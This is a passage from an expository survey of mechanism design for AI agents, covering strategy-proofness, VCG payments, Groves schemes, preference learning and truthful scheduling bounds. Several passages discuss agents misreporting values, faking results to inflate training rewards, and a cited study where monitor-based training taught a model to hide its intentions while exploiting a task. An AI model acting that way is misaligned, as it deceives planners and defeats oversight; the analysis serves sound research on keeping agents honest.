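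If each agent's values depend only on its own type, the condition is equivalent to strategy-proofness. It is weaker than strategy-proofness when one agent's values depend on what another knows. For example, A's research may be worth less if B has already solved the same problem. If B lies about this, A may do better by adjusting its own report. The planner can then at best find a mechanism in which each agent does best by being honest as long as the others are honest.

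A planner that doesn't rely on detailed knowledge of the agents' beliefs may have to accept a worse plan. Bergemann and colleagues describe a mechanism that scores each AI agent on its predictions of the other agents' reports. If the planner can hand out unlimited rewards without any loss to itself, and agents of different types hold different beliefs about the others, it can bring about any outcome. But it must know those beliefs in detail, which Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge may be a reason to prefer more robust mechanisms.

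Where beliefs do matter, Doug's regress returns. In the running example, B may estimate C's value for a first unit, C may estimate B's estimate, B may estimate that, and so on. In the 1960s, the economist John Harsanyi proposed including all these layers in an agent's type. But if a type contains beliefs about other types, which also contain beliefs, it is not obvious that a complete list of types can exist.

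Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir proved in 1985 that it can. They constructed what economists call the universal type space, which contains every consistent sequence of beliefs about beliefs. With two agents in symmetric positions, its structure is

T = Δ(Θ × T),

where Θ is the set of possible facts, T is the set of types, and Δ stands for all probability distributions over what follows. In other words, each type is a set of probabilities for the facts and for the other agent's type. The regress is endless but does not make the problem ill-defined, just as a third is a definite number although its decimal expansion never ends.

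Bergemann and colleagues construct a similar space for AI agents, where the uncertain facts include the agents' preferences and abilities. They call it a benchmark because nobody knows whether present systems have sophisticated beliefs about other systems' beliefs, and future systems may reason about such beliefs better than people do.

A planner could not use the whole space in practice, because no agent could write out an infinite sequence of beliefs, and cutting the sequence short can change the answer. In a 1989 example by Ariel Rubinstein, two players want to coordinate but can communicate only by messages that occasionally get lost, each confirming the last. However many confirmations arrive, the players still do not take the action that would be safe if the facts were common knowledge. A planner that modelled only the first ten layers of belief could therefore be wrong because of the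 eleventh. This is a good reason to choose a rule like the middle report, for which none of the layers matter.

AI agents may also be able to escape the regress in a way that people can't. Hadfield and Koh discuss agents that can read one another's source code, an idea that Moshe Tennenholtz formalised in 2004. Suppose two programs play a game once, and each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. If each program cooperates only when the other's code is identical to its own, neither gains by switching to a different program. Checking that two programs are identical is easy, but Hadfield and Koh stress that the goals of systems built with machine learning are opaque, so a planner could have an agent's complete code and still not know the agent's goals.

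### Whether AI agents have stable aims

A mechanism gives an agent a reason to be honest by making honesty serve the agent's aims, so it works only if the agent has aims. The evidence on whether present AI agents have them is mixed. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments by Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in which language models behaved much like the agents in economics textbooks, with consistent preferences over outcomes, risks and delays. They also cite work by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) that challenges the idea that such preferences are stable and steerable. Hadfield and Koh consider the evidence insufficient to settle the question even for the models of 2025, and warn that findings about one generation may not hold for the next.

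Bergemann and colleagues offer two interpretations of an AI system's preferences. They may result from the rewards used in training, in which case the system is optimising for something, even if nobody knows what. Or they may be just a convenient way to describe coherent behaviour. If an agent's choices are consistent enough, an outsider can predict them as if the agent were maximising some quantity, whatever its internal workings. Mechanism design needs only the second kind of preference. Bergemann and colleagues expect commercial pressure to make AI systems more coherent, because incoherent ones are less useful.

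They add that these preferences depend on the agent's instructions. This matters less when a mechanism makes honesty the agent's best choice for every possible value, because the planner can then treat the prompt as one more thing it does not know about the agent. For example, C might value its first unit of computing capacity at 5 when its prompt tells it to make its team succeed, and at 2 when the prompt tells it to think of the whole company. Such a mechanism makes honesty C's best choice in both cases.

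Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, reaches the opposite conclusion about the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges each agent for the losses its report causes the others. Guo claims to prove that, when preferences depend on prompts, there is always some combination of prompts that makes lying profitable. But the proof reverses the sign of the payment, so agents are paid for the losses they cause. With the correct sign, an agent still does best by honestly reporting whatever values it holds at the time.

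Changing preferences cause more trouble when they change between an agent's report and its action. An agent may report under one prompt and act under another, by which time it may no longer want to follow an instruction it would have accepted earlier. The planner's question is also part of the prompt, so its wording may alter the preferences it is meant to reveal. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility that an agent will deliberately change its future preferences because the changed version will be better at getting what the agent wants now.

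People may also choose an agent's preferences for strategic reasons. Hadfield and Koh describe a game in which people choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain. An owner may do well with an agent that does not much mind walking away from a deal, but if all owners choose such agents, they may lose much of what they could have shared. A strategy-proof mechanism removes the incentive to do this. If C's owner gives it a prompt that makes it sincerely value a unit at 20, the outcome is the same as if C had lied. No lie would have served the owner's real interests better than the truth, so the prompt does not either. The same reasoning applies to an agent that changes its own preferences before it reports.

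A designer can also assume less about what agents want. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes an auction in which several language models jointly write a text. Each model submits a bid and its preferred probabilities for the next word or part of a word, and the mechanism combines them. The designer assumes only that a model prefers a combined result that is clearly closer to its own probabilities. If one result is closer for some words and further away for others, the designer makes no assumption about which the model prefers.

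Agents also make mistakes. Guo estimated how often four language models, including GPT-4, departed from the best strategy in 500 games that required looking at most two steps ahead. The rates ranged from 13 to 22 per cent. Preference reversals caused by the prompt accounted for only 1.5 to 3.1 percentage points, so most of the departures were mistakes. The models are several generations old, so these rates are probably a poor guide to the agents of late 2026.

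Accidental misreports do more damage to some mechanisms than to others. Suppose each of 100 agents misreports by accident 5 per cent of the time, independently of the rest. The chance that they all report correctly is 0.6 per cent. If honesty is best only when everyone else is honest, each agent has reason to doubt that honesty is best. Under a strategy-proof mechanism, where honesty is best whatever the others report, the same mistakes make the plan worse but give no agent a reason to lie.

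An agent must also be able to see that honesty is best. The economist Shengwu Li calls a mechanism obviously strategy-proof if, whenever an agent has to choose, the worst possible outcome of honesty is at least as good as the best possible outcome of lying. Letting agents take turns picking from the remaining machines meets this standard, since each agent gets the machine it picks. The middle-report rule does not, because a site has to think through several cases to see that lying doesn't help. Guo recommends obviously strategy-proof mechanisms for language models because they require little reasoning about what might happen.

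If an agent's aims were so unstable that no incentive could influence it, its false reports would be errors with no consistent purpose. Unbiased errors tend to cancel out across many independent agents. But if a planner's local agents are all copies of one model, they may misunderstand the same question in the same way. Every agent might then overstate its depot's needs by a tenth, and the planner would be as badly misinformed as if the agents had agreed to lie.

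## Payments that make truthful reporting the best choice

The middle-report rule for the cold store works without payments because each site has an ideal temperature and gains nothing from going past it. The teams in the running example always want more computing capacity, and C can claim that a unit worth 5 to it is worth 20 because it pays nothing for exaggerating. The planner could stop this by charging for units, but it has to find the right charge.

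If the planner charged each agent whatever that agent claimed, agents would understate their values instead of overstating them. An honest B would pay 8 for a unit worth 8 and gain nothing. If A and C report honestly, B can win the unit with any claim above 6, so it should claim just over 6. To find that figure, B again has to guess what the others will report while they guess what B will report.

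### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism takes its name from three economists, William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. Under this mechanism, an agent's report affects what it gets, but the price depends only on what the others report. The planner takes three steps:

1. It asks every agent for its values.
2. It chooses the plan with the highest reported total.
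3. It charges each agent the loss that the agent's presence causes the others. This is the best total the others could have had without the agent, minus what they get under the chosen plan.

If everyone in the running example is honest, A and B get one unit each. Without A, the units would go to B and C, for a total value of 13. With A present, B's unit is worth 8 and C gets nothing, so A pays 13 − 8 = 5. Without B, A would get both units, worth 16. With B present, A gets one unit worth 10, so B pays 16 − 10 = 6. C's presence doesn't change what the others get, so C pays nothing. After payments, A gains 5, B gains 2 and C gains 0.

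Now suppose C claims 20 for its first unit. It wins a unit, and A gets the other. The others would have had 18 without C and now have only A's 10, so C pays 8 for a unit worth 5. Other misreports do no better:

| Misreport | Resulting plan | True value of plan | Liar's gain after paying | Gain if honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C claims 20 for its first unit | One each to A and C | 15 | 5 − 8 = −3 | 0 |
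| C claims 20 and 12 for its two units | Both to C | 9 | 9 − 18 = −9 | 0 |
| A claims 9 for its second unit | Both to A | 16 | 16 − 13 = 3 | 5 |
| B claims 5 for its first unit | Both to A | 16 | 0 | 2 |
| B claims 7 for its first unit | One each to A and B | 18 | 8 − 6 = 2 | 2 |

In each case, the liar loses exactly as much as the plan does. To see why, let r<sub>j</sub>(x) be the value that agent j reports for plan x, and let x* be the plan that the planner chooses. Agent i pays

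p<sub>i</sub> = max<sub>x</sub> Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> r<sub>j</sub>(x) − Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> r<sub>j</sub>(x*),

where the sums run over every agent except i. If the plan is truly worth v<sub>i</sub>(x*) to agent i, then after paying it has

v<sub>i</sub>(x*) + Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> r<sub>j</sub>(x*) − max<sub>x</sub> Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> r<sub>j</sub>(x).

The last term does not depend on agent i's report, so agent i can influence only the first two. These add up to the total value of the plan, using agent i's true value and the others' reported values. If agent i is honest, the planner maximises this same total and so picks the plan that is best for agent i. A misreport cannot lead to a plan with a higher total, so agent i cannot gain by lying. This holds whatever the others report, even if they are dishonest.

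Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* presents money as a way around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which works if each agent cares about the value it gets from the plan plus any money it receives, both measured on the same scale. Nisan also points out that the last term in agent i's payment could be anything that i's report does not affect. Without that term, the planner would have to pay each agent the total reported value of the others, which is 8 for A, 10 for B and 18 for C, or 36 in total for a plan worth 18. With the term included, and no negative values, the planner never pays an agent, and no honest agent loses by taking part.

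A and B pay different amounts for identical units. This may look unfair, but a single price would give A a reason to lie. Suppose the planner raised one price for everyone until the agents wanted only two units. If the agents were honest, the price would stop at 6, where A gives up its second unit. If A pretended that its second unit was worth only 4, the price would stop at 5, and A would save 1. Under VCG, the same lie would save A nothing, because A pays 5 whenever it wins exactly one unit, and that charge depends only on B's and C's reports.

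VCG also works in cases where no single price does. For example, C's project might need two units to run at all and then be worth 19. The planner gives both units to C and charges it 18, the combined value A and B would otherwise have got from them, so C still gains 1.

### Misreported costs and shared projects

The same method deals with padded costs. Suppose the planner needs one part, and three sites can supply it at costs of 4, 7 and 9. If the planner paid the cheapest site its stated cost, that site would claim just under 7. Under VCG, the planner buys from the site with the lowest stated cost and pays it the second-lowest stated cost, which is 7 if everyone is honest.

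The cheapest site then makes a profit of 3. It would still receive 7 if it claimed a cost of 6, but it would lose the order if it claimed 8. The second site could win by claiming a cost of 3, but it would receive only 4 for a part that costs it 7 to make. The planner pays 3 more than the cheapest site's cost and in return learns which site is cheapest.

Agents can also misreport how much they value something they would all share. Suppose a data link costs 12, and three agents value it at 5, 6 and 4. The total is 15, so the planner should build it. Without the first agent's value, the total would be only 10 and the planner would not build the link, so the first agent pays the missing 2. By the same rule, the second agent pays 3 and the third pays 1. None of them can gain by pretending not to need the link, but their payments cover only half its cost.

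### From auctions to organisations

Vickrey's 1961 paper was about auctions. When the planner has a single item to allocate, VCG becomes a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Clarke's 1971 paper was about public goods, such as a bridge that everyone can use.

*Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) applied the idea to planned organisations. It began with the debate about socialism and described a dilemma for a central planning bureau. If the bureau sends detailed instructions to everyone, it must ensure that a vast amount of information is accurate. If it lets others decide, it must motivate them to behave as prescribed. These are again the problems of honesty and obedience, and Groves noted that any large organisation has them.

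The organisation in Groves's model has a head and several units, and the units affect one another only through the head's decisions. It could be a firm with many plants or a national economy under a central plan. Each unit's manager knows things the head does not and may profit from misreporting them. Marschak and Radner had studied teams whose members share an aim. Groves compared three schemes for paying self-interested managers so that they would behave like such a team.

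The first scheme pays a manager an ordinary wage only for making the right decision, so the head must already know what the right decision was. The second gives each manager a share of the organisation's total profit. The head then needs to know only the total, but everyone shares the cost of one manager's bad decision. The third pays each manager their own unit's profit, plus the profit that the head expects the other units to make given their messages, minus a fixed charge. Groves proved that this gives each manager a reason to send accurate information and make the right decisions, as long as the others do so too. The head needs no further information, not even how accurate the messages are.

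The proof assumes that the units' circumstances are independent, so one manager's observations carry no information about another's. Groves showed that the scheme amounts to charging units for the resources they receive, though generally at a different price for each unit.

*Incentives in a Divisionalized Firm* (Groves and Loeb, 1979) gives a stronger result, in which a manager does best by being honest whatever the others report. Headquarters treats every report as true and chooses the plan that looks best. If a division's report does not change that plan, its manager's score is the division's actual profit. If it does, headquarters subtracts the total loss to the other divisions, as calculated from their reports. In the running example, the managers of A, B and C would score 5, 2 and 0.

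Profit sharing gives weaker protection than VCG. Suppose B mistakenly reports 12 for its second unit, which is worth 3. The planner gives both units to B, and the plan is worth 11. If all three managers share the total profit and C knows about B's mistake, C gains by claiming 11 for its first unit. The planner then gives one unit each to A and C, and the plan is worth 15. C's lie helps everyone, but C had to guess what B would report, and a wrong guess could have made the plan worse. Under VCG, C would have to pay 10 for a unit worth 5 if it told the same lie, so it would report honestly and B's mistake would go uncorrected.

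Groves and Loeb assumed that managers care only about their scores and do not mind hard work. Cohen and Loeb dropped this assumption in *The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard* (1984). They found that a reinterpreted version of Groves's scheme still works when there is no uncertainty and headquarters wants the highest profit before paying its managers. In effect, headquarters then counts the managers' effort as a cost to the firm. Profit sharing generally fails, and may encourage a manager to send false information to get an allocation that requires less work.

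### What counts as payment for an AI agent

An AI agent that doesn't care who gets the resources needs no payment to report truthfully. *Asymmetric Information, Incentives and Intrafirm Resource Allocation* notes that headquarters can simply ask divisional managers for the facts if they are indifferent to the allocation. But a company that trains or instructs each agent to improve its own team's results gives the agent a reason to lie. The company then needs a payment that the agent will weigh against those results.

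The agent must also value a transfer of 1 as much as a research result worth 1. Suppose C cares only half as much about the transfer. The payment of 8 then counts as 4, and C gains 1 by claiming 20. If B cares twice as much about transfers as about results, its payment of 6 counts as 12, and it will understate its value to avoid winning. The plan suffers when the agents weigh transfers at different rates. If all three discounted transfers by half, they would all double their reported values and the plan would stay the same.

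Even at the right rate, a transfer reveals only what the agent values. Suppose C likes running large experiments so much that it values a unit at 9. It will truthfully report 9, take the unit from B and pay 8. But to the planner, C's results are still worth only 5 and the plan is worth 15.

Money is the most familiar transfer, and it suits agents that belong to different firms. *Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, van Ryzin and Li, 2026) combines VCG with a system in which a retailer's planning agent and its suppliers' agents work out a joint delivery plan. A coordinator proposes a plan and a set of prices, each agent replies with the plan it would prefer, and the coordinator adjusts the proposal until they agree. The coordinator then calculates the payments by solving the problem again, leaving out one agent at a time.

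Suppose that when the retailer orders as usual, it makes 100 and a supplier makes 50, while a joint plan would give them 95 and 70. The supplier pays the retailer the 5 that the retailer loses under the plan and keeps 65. The supplier gets the whole joint gain of 15, so it has no reason to distort the plan by misreporting its costs. The retailer could also charge a flat fee of 6 to get part of the gain. The fee does not depend on the supplier's report, so it would not affect the supplier's honesty, but the supplier would refuse to take part if the fee were too high.

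These payments go to the firm that owns an AI agent, so they influence the agent only through that firm. An owner that profits from honest reports has a reason to make its agent honest, but it may not know how. If the agent has developed aims of its own, the owner is the one who loses money when it lies. And if the planner already owns every agent, a payment only moves money between its own accounts.

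Such a planner could give each agent a budget of computing credits instead. *Cost-Effective Communication (2025)* describes an auction of this general kind, in which language agents bid to send messages. The mechanism selects a set of messages that fits within a limited communication budget and charges each winning agent a VCG payment. The agents learn to bid well through reinforcement learning, which makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely.

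An agent values credits only for what it can buy with them later. If C has 20 credits that expire at midnight and nothing else to spend them on, it loses nothing by paying 8, so it can safely claim 20 again. The same is true if the planner refills the budget of any team that runs out. If the credits carry over, their value depends on how much computing the team will need and what that computing will cost. A team that expects a busy month will therefore give more weight to the same charge than a team that expects a quiet one.

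A third kind of transfer is a training reward. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process? (2026)* points out that engineers who train groups of cooperating agents already use the VCG formula for another purpose. They give each agent a difference reward, which is the team's result minus the result the team would have had without that agent. In the running example, A's reward is 18 − 13 = 5, B's is 18 − 16 = 2 and C's is 0, exactly what each gains under VCG. The engineers subtract the second figure because this reduces noise in the training signal without changing which behaviour the training favours. When the planner uses the same formula, truthful reporting becomes each agent's best choice.

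A firm that buys a machine benefits from it directly, so nobody has to measure that benefit for the payment to work. But an AI agent in training gets credit for its team's results only if the trainer measures them and adds them to the reward. If C claims 20, receives a unit and produces results worth 5, its reward should be 5 − 8 = −3, and training will discourage the claim. If C can make those results look as if they were worth 9, its reward is 1, and training will encourage both the false claim and the faked results.

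### Free and unlimited rewards

Groves suggested treating managers' pay as "success indicators" instead of money, in which case the total need not match any fixed share of the organisation's profit. Bergemann and colleagues go further in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, giving an example in which the designer can make AI agents' rewards as large as it likes and need not spend any money to do so.

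If rewards were free, the planner would not have to fund payments for honesty. Paying out 36 for a plan worth 18 would be absurd in money, but the planner could award 36 points at no expense. If rewards were unbounded, the planner could make them large enough to outweigh any private reason to lie. Suppose an agent could gain at most 5 by lying, but the lie would lower its expected score under a scoring rule by at least 0.01. If the planner multiplies the score by more than 500, the agent loses more than it gains by lying. Bergemann and colleagues use a step of this kind in their mechanism that scores agents on their predictions of one another's reports.

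This fails if the agent does not care about the reward. If training has left C wanting its team to succeed but indifferent to its own score, multiplying that score by 500 makes no difference. The preferences that emerge from training are often opaque, so a planner may know exactly which reward it used and still not know what the agent wants.

Large rewards can also make cheating more profitable. A reward can depend only on what an evaluator observes, and if an agent can falsify the observation, a reward 500 times as large makes falsifying it 500 times as profitable. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which training against a monitor that read a model's reasoning could teach the model to hide its intentions while it kept exploiting the task. Rewarding figures that look honest could similarly teach agents to produce false figures that look honest.

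A reward can also affect an agent that does not understand it. Bergemann and colleagues distinguish an agent that anticipates how its report will affect its later treatment from one that repeated selection has shaped. If developers retrain or remove the agents they catch lying, the dishonest habits they miss will survive, even in agents that never think about strategy. A training reward therefore needs to make honesty the best choice in the cases the planner cannot check as well as in those it can.

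In practice, a larger reward may not have a proportionally larger effect. *Cost-Effective Communication* trains agents with a clipped objective, which limits how much an agent gains from a large change in its behaviour in one training step. Even a correct VCG payment does not guarantee honesty in current models. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* found that truthfulness in a sealed-bid VCG auction depended on the model.

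### Agents that cannot state their costs

VCG requires agents to report their values or costs, but an agent may not be able to put a figure on them. A household can say whether it would rather delay its washing or turn down its heating, but probably not what each would cost it. Weitzman's procedure dealt with managers who could not describe everything their firm could do, but it relied on honest answers. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems by learning costs from comparisons.

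A central planner in their model wants to divide a task among agents at the lowest total cost. It proceeds as follows:

1. It chooses pairs of possible allocations that will reveal as much as possible about each agent's costs.
2. It asks each agent which allocation in each pair it prefers.
3. It estimates each agent's costs from the answers.
4. It uses the estimates to find the cheapest plan and calculate VCG payments.

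The planner expects even honest agents to answer somewhat randomly. In the model, an agent picks the better of two options with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−g</sup>), where g is the difference in value between them. The agent picks the better option 73 per cent of the time when g is 1, and about 95 per cent of the time when g is 3. The planner can therefore infer how strongly an agent prefers one option to another from how consistently the agent picks it.

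Estimated costs are never exactly right, so honesty is only approximately best. Landolt and colleagues prove that, with high probability, an agent can gain at most a small margin by answering dishonestly. This margin shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of comparisons per agent, so quadrupling the comparisons roughly halves it. An honest agent can lose at most the same margin by taking part. If all N agents are honest, the total cost exceeds the lowest possible cost by at most about N times the margin.

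In a version with many rounds, the planner alternates between asking questions and using what it has learned, and spends longer and longer on the second. While asking, it pays fixed amounts and chooses test allocations without using the answers, so lying brings no immediate benefit. The most an agent can gain by lying over T rounds grows roughly as T<sup>2/3</sup>. The most it can gain per round, on average, therefore shrinks towards zero, but slowly. Running a thousand times as many rounds reduces this maximum to about a tenth.

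Landolt and colleagues tested the method in a simulated electricity market. Households had to adjust their heating and cooling by a total of 15 kilowatt-hours, and their true cost parameters ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. One household answered as if its parameters were higher or lower than they were. The table shows the most that household gained in any run with 1,000 comparisons, under VCG and under a rule that paid each household its estimated cost.

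| Shift in the household's cost parameters | Largest gain when paid estimated cost | Largest gain under VCG |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.40 | −0.04 |
| −0.1 | −0.14 | +0.01 |
| +0.1 | +0.19 | +0.03 |
| +0.2 | +0.22 | +0.01 |

Agents clearly gained by exaggerating their costs under the first rule, but exaggeration almost never mattered under VCG. The simulation tried only four simple lies, and a capable agent might find better ones. But the theorem covers every possible pattern of answers, so a cleverer lie could not beat the margin if the model's assumptions hold. One assumption is that each agent's cost is a weighted sum of features the planner already knows, such as the square of the energy adjustment in each room. If an agent's costs depend on something else, the planner cannot learn them correctly from any number of comparisons.

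A thousand questions would exhaust most households, but an AI agent could answer them in moments. However, the agent might always pick the cheaper option, which would reveal which option is cheaper but not by how much. Landolt and colleagues' margin also grows when answers are nearly certain. The planner could address this by attaching payments to the options. If an honest agent switches to the more expensive option only when it comes with an extra payment of at least 2, the difference in cost must be about 2.

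## What the planner gives up to get the truth

VCG finds the plan with the highest total value, but a planner may have another goal, such as finishing a batch of work as early as possible. That finish time depends only on when the last machine finishes. For a goal like this, a truthful mechanism can produce a much worse plan than the planner could make with honest agents.

### The scheduling problem

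*Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Nisan and Ronen, 2001) studies a planner that divides tasks among n machines. Each machine privately knows how long it would take to do each task, and a machine that is fast at one task may be slow at another. The planner wants the last machine to finish as early as possible. Each machine wants to maximize its payment minus its working time, with one hour counted as one unit of payment.

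VCG instead minimises the total working time by giving each task to the machine that reports the shortest time for it. Suppose there are ten machines and ten tasks, and each task takes machine 1 an hour and any other machine 61 minutes. VCG gives all ten tasks to machine 1, which takes ten hours. If each machine did one task, the work would take 61 minutes.

*Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling* (Li, 2026) gives this example for any number of machines, n. As the difference in speed shrinks, VCG's finishing time approaches n times that of the best schedule. It is never worse than that, because VCG takes at most the sum of the shortest times for all the tasks, and no schedule on n machines can finish in less than 1/n of that sum.

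With honest machines, the planner could simply use the best schedule. With selfish ones, it may be unable to find payments that support it. Suppose two machines share four tasks, and machine 2 needs an hour for each. The planner would like to treat machine 1 differently in two cases:

| | Machine 1's time for tasks 1 and 2 | Machine 1's time for tasks 3 and 4 | Best tasks for machine 1 | Finishing time |
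|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 1 hour each | 1 hour each | 1 and 2 | 2 hours |
| Case 2 | 0.1 hours each | 1.1 hours each | 1, 2 and 3 | 1.3 hours |

In case 2, the planner must pay machine 1 at least 1.1 extra for task 3. Otherwise the machine would report the times from case 1 and avoid the task. But in case 1, the machine would then report the times from case 2, do task 3 in an hour and receive at least 1.1 for it, so no payment prevents both lies. If the planner keeps the best schedule for case 1, it must leave task 3 with machine 2 in case 2, and the work takes 2 hours instead of 1.3.

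Nisan and Ronen used this kind of reasoning to show that no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee finishing in less than twice the best time. A mechanism is deterministic if the same reports always lead to the same plan. They conjectured that the limit is n times the best time, which would mean that no such mechanism has a better guarantee than VCG.

Over two decades, researchers raised the limit they could prove from 2 to 2.41, 2.61, 2.75 and 3, and then to a figure that grows with the square root of n. *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács, 2023) then proved that the limit is n.

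The proof depends on finding a hub, a machine that shares one task with each of the others. Only the hub and the machine it shares with can do a shared task in a reasonable time, and the hub also has a task that only it can do. With ten machines, there are nine shared tasks. Suppose each of the other machines needs an hour for its shared task, and the hub needs an hour for its own task. If every machine does one task, all the work is done in an hour.

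A truthful mechanism has a cut-off for each shared task. With the other reports fixed, the hub gets the task if it reports a time below the cut-off and loses it if the time is above. Christodoulou and colleagues showed that if a deterministic truthful mechanism has any guarantee, some large set of tasks contains a hub whose nine cut-offs add up to about nine hours or more, and which still gets all nine tasks when its times rise to just below the cut-offs at once. The hub then spends about nine hours on shared tasks and one on its own, so the work takes about ten hours instead of one.

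This result is a serious problem for the compliance argument. The planner in the proof has unlimited computing power and the machines do every task they receive, so the whole loss comes from having to make honesty in the machines' interest. By the revelation principle, the planner cannot avoid this loss by letting the machines lie, as long as each machine has a message that is best for it whatever the others send.

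How much the planner loses depends on how much the machines can hide. If they differ only in speed, and the planner knows how much work each task involves, each machine's private information is a single number. A truthful mechanism can then find the best schedule.

### What randomisation changes

A planner can also use randomness. In a universally truthful mechanism, it picks a deterministic truthful mechanism at random, so honesty is best even for a machine that knows which one was picked. In a mechanism that is truthful in expectation, honesty only has to be best on average over the random choices. Nisan and Ronen found a universally truthful mechanism for two machines that takes at most 7/4 of the best time on average, which is better than the limit of 2 for deterministic truthful mechanisms. For years, nobody could rule out a randomised truthful mechanism that stayed within a small constant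 factor of the best time for any number of machines.

Researchers ruled this out in autumn 2026. In September, *Universally truthful mechanisms for scheduling* (Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2026) proved that the factor must be at least about n/12 for a large class of universally truthful mechanisms. In November, three papers proved that no mechanism that is truthful in expectation can guarantee a factor below (n + 1)/2: *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling* by the same five researchers, Li's paper, and *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* by Wang, Xu and Zhang. This limit also applies to universally truthful mechanisms, since they are all truthful in expectation.

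The hub helps explain the figure. Suppose a single shared task takes an hour on either of two machines. A planner that treats machines alike will give it to each with probability one half. If the planner could look at all the tasks together, it could identify the hub and give it only its own task. Li proved that truthfulness prevents this. For any mechanism that is truthful in expectation and has a finite guarantee, there is another with the same guarantee in which a machine's chance of getting a task almost always depends only on the reported times for that task. With ten machines, the hub can then expect to get its own task and half of the nine shared tasks, for a total of 5.5 hours of work.

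Li also found matching mechanisms for two, three, and seven or more machines. The table shows the best possible guarantees as multiples of the best finishing time.

| Machines | Deterministic | Truthful in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | about 1.506 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 50.5 |

AI systems helped with all three November proofs. Li credits ChatGPT with discovering the main one. Anastasiadis and colleagues wrote their September paper without AI and then developed the stronger result in long discussions with AI models, mainly ChatGPT 6. Wang and colleagues had help from GPT-6 Astra.

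These limits describe worst cases, and a planner may do much better in ordinary ones. Anastasiadis and colleagues cite work by Giannakopoulos and Kyropoulou in which running times are independent random draws and, under certain symmetry assumptions, VCG's factor grows more slowly than the logarithm of n. Other researchers have designed mechanisms that use predictions of the running times. If the predictions are accurate, the planner finishes within a constant factor of the best time, and if they are wrong, the factor is still at most proportional to n. The limits also assume that the planner cannot check afterwards how long each task really took.

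### Payments that do not balance

If the planner does want the highest total value, VCG finds the best plan, but the payments may be a problem. In the running example, A pays 5 and B pays 6. A planner that owns all three agents can keep the total of 11, but if the agents belong to separate firms, the firms may want it back.

If the planner returns a third of the money to each agent, each gets 3.67. C can then gain by claiming that its first unit is worth 7.9. It still wins nothing, but A and B each pay 7.9, which raises the total to 15.8 and C's share to 5.27.

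Refunds are safe if each agent's refund depends only on what the others report. For example, the planner could give each agent a third of what it would have collected without that agent. It would have collected 7 without A, 9 without B and 9 without C, so the refunds are 2.33, 3 and 3. No agent can affect its own refund, but 2.67 of the 11 is left over.

The economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in the 1970s that this problem is general. Nisan and Ronen report that, under mild assumptions, only VCG payments make honesty each agent's best choice, whatever the others report, when the planner always chooses the plan with the highest total. Refunds cannot in general make these payments add up to zero while keeping the agents honest. If the planner keeps the remainder, it also has a reason to cheat. B cannot see C's report, so the planner could charge B 7.9 and claim that C's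 report required it.

VCG can also leave the planner short of money. Suppose one site owns a machine that it values at 4, and another site values it at 10, so the first should sell it to the second. Under VCG, the buyer pays 4, the value that the seller gives up, and the seller receives 10, the value that the buyer gains. The planner has to pay the difference of 6.

Suppose a buyer and a seller each know only their own value for an item, the ranges of possible values overlap, and either may refuse to take part. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism can then ensure that they trade exactly when it is worthwhile, unless it uses outside money. This is true even if honesty only has to be the best choice for someone who expects the other side to be honest.

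If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12, VCG needs an average subsidy of 2 per pair, which equals the average gain from trade. Without a subsidy, the best mechanism lets the two trade only when the buyer's value is at least 3 higher than the seller's, which loses about 16 per cent of the possible gains.

The theorem applies to markets as much as to planners, but a planner with authority over both sites can order the seller to take part, which a market can't do. The planner can then use a scheme from the late 1970s by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, in which the payments always add up to zero. But the planner must know how likely each value is, and honesty is best only for agents that expect the others to be honest.

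### Longer messages and harder calculations

Selfish agents may have to send more information than honest ones, because the planner needs the extra information to calculate payments. Suppose one item should go to whichever of two agents values it more, and each value is a whole number from 0 to 1,023, which takes ten bits to send. If the agents are honest, 11 bits are enough: the first reports its value, and the second replies with one bit saying whether its own is higher. But to keep the first agent honest, the planner must charge it roughly the second agent's value, which the second agent never stated. Fadel and Segal (2009), in *The communication cost of selfishness*, proved that no payments can keep the agents honest under this procedure. Reporting both values in full takes 20 bits.

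An AI agent can easily send a few extra bits, but hiding something from an agent can require exponentially more communication. Fadel and Segal describe a manager with a private goal and an expert with aims of its own. Suppose the manager has one of 1,024 goals, and the expert knows which of two methods suits each. The manager could state its goal in ten bits and get a one-bit answer, but an expert that knows the goal can steer the result towards its own aims. If the manager hides the goal to keep the expert honest, the expert has to send all 1,024 answers. If the goal had 20 more yes-or-no features, the expert would have to send over a billion answers.

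Fadel and Segal also found cases where getting honest answers takes little extra communication, including the choice of the plan with the highest total value. The agents can find that plan by any procedure that would work if they were honest. Each agent then reports how much the plan is worth to it, and the planner pays each agent the sum of the others' reports. This would suit the planning procedures that exchange prices and proposals, but it is expensive if the payments are in money.

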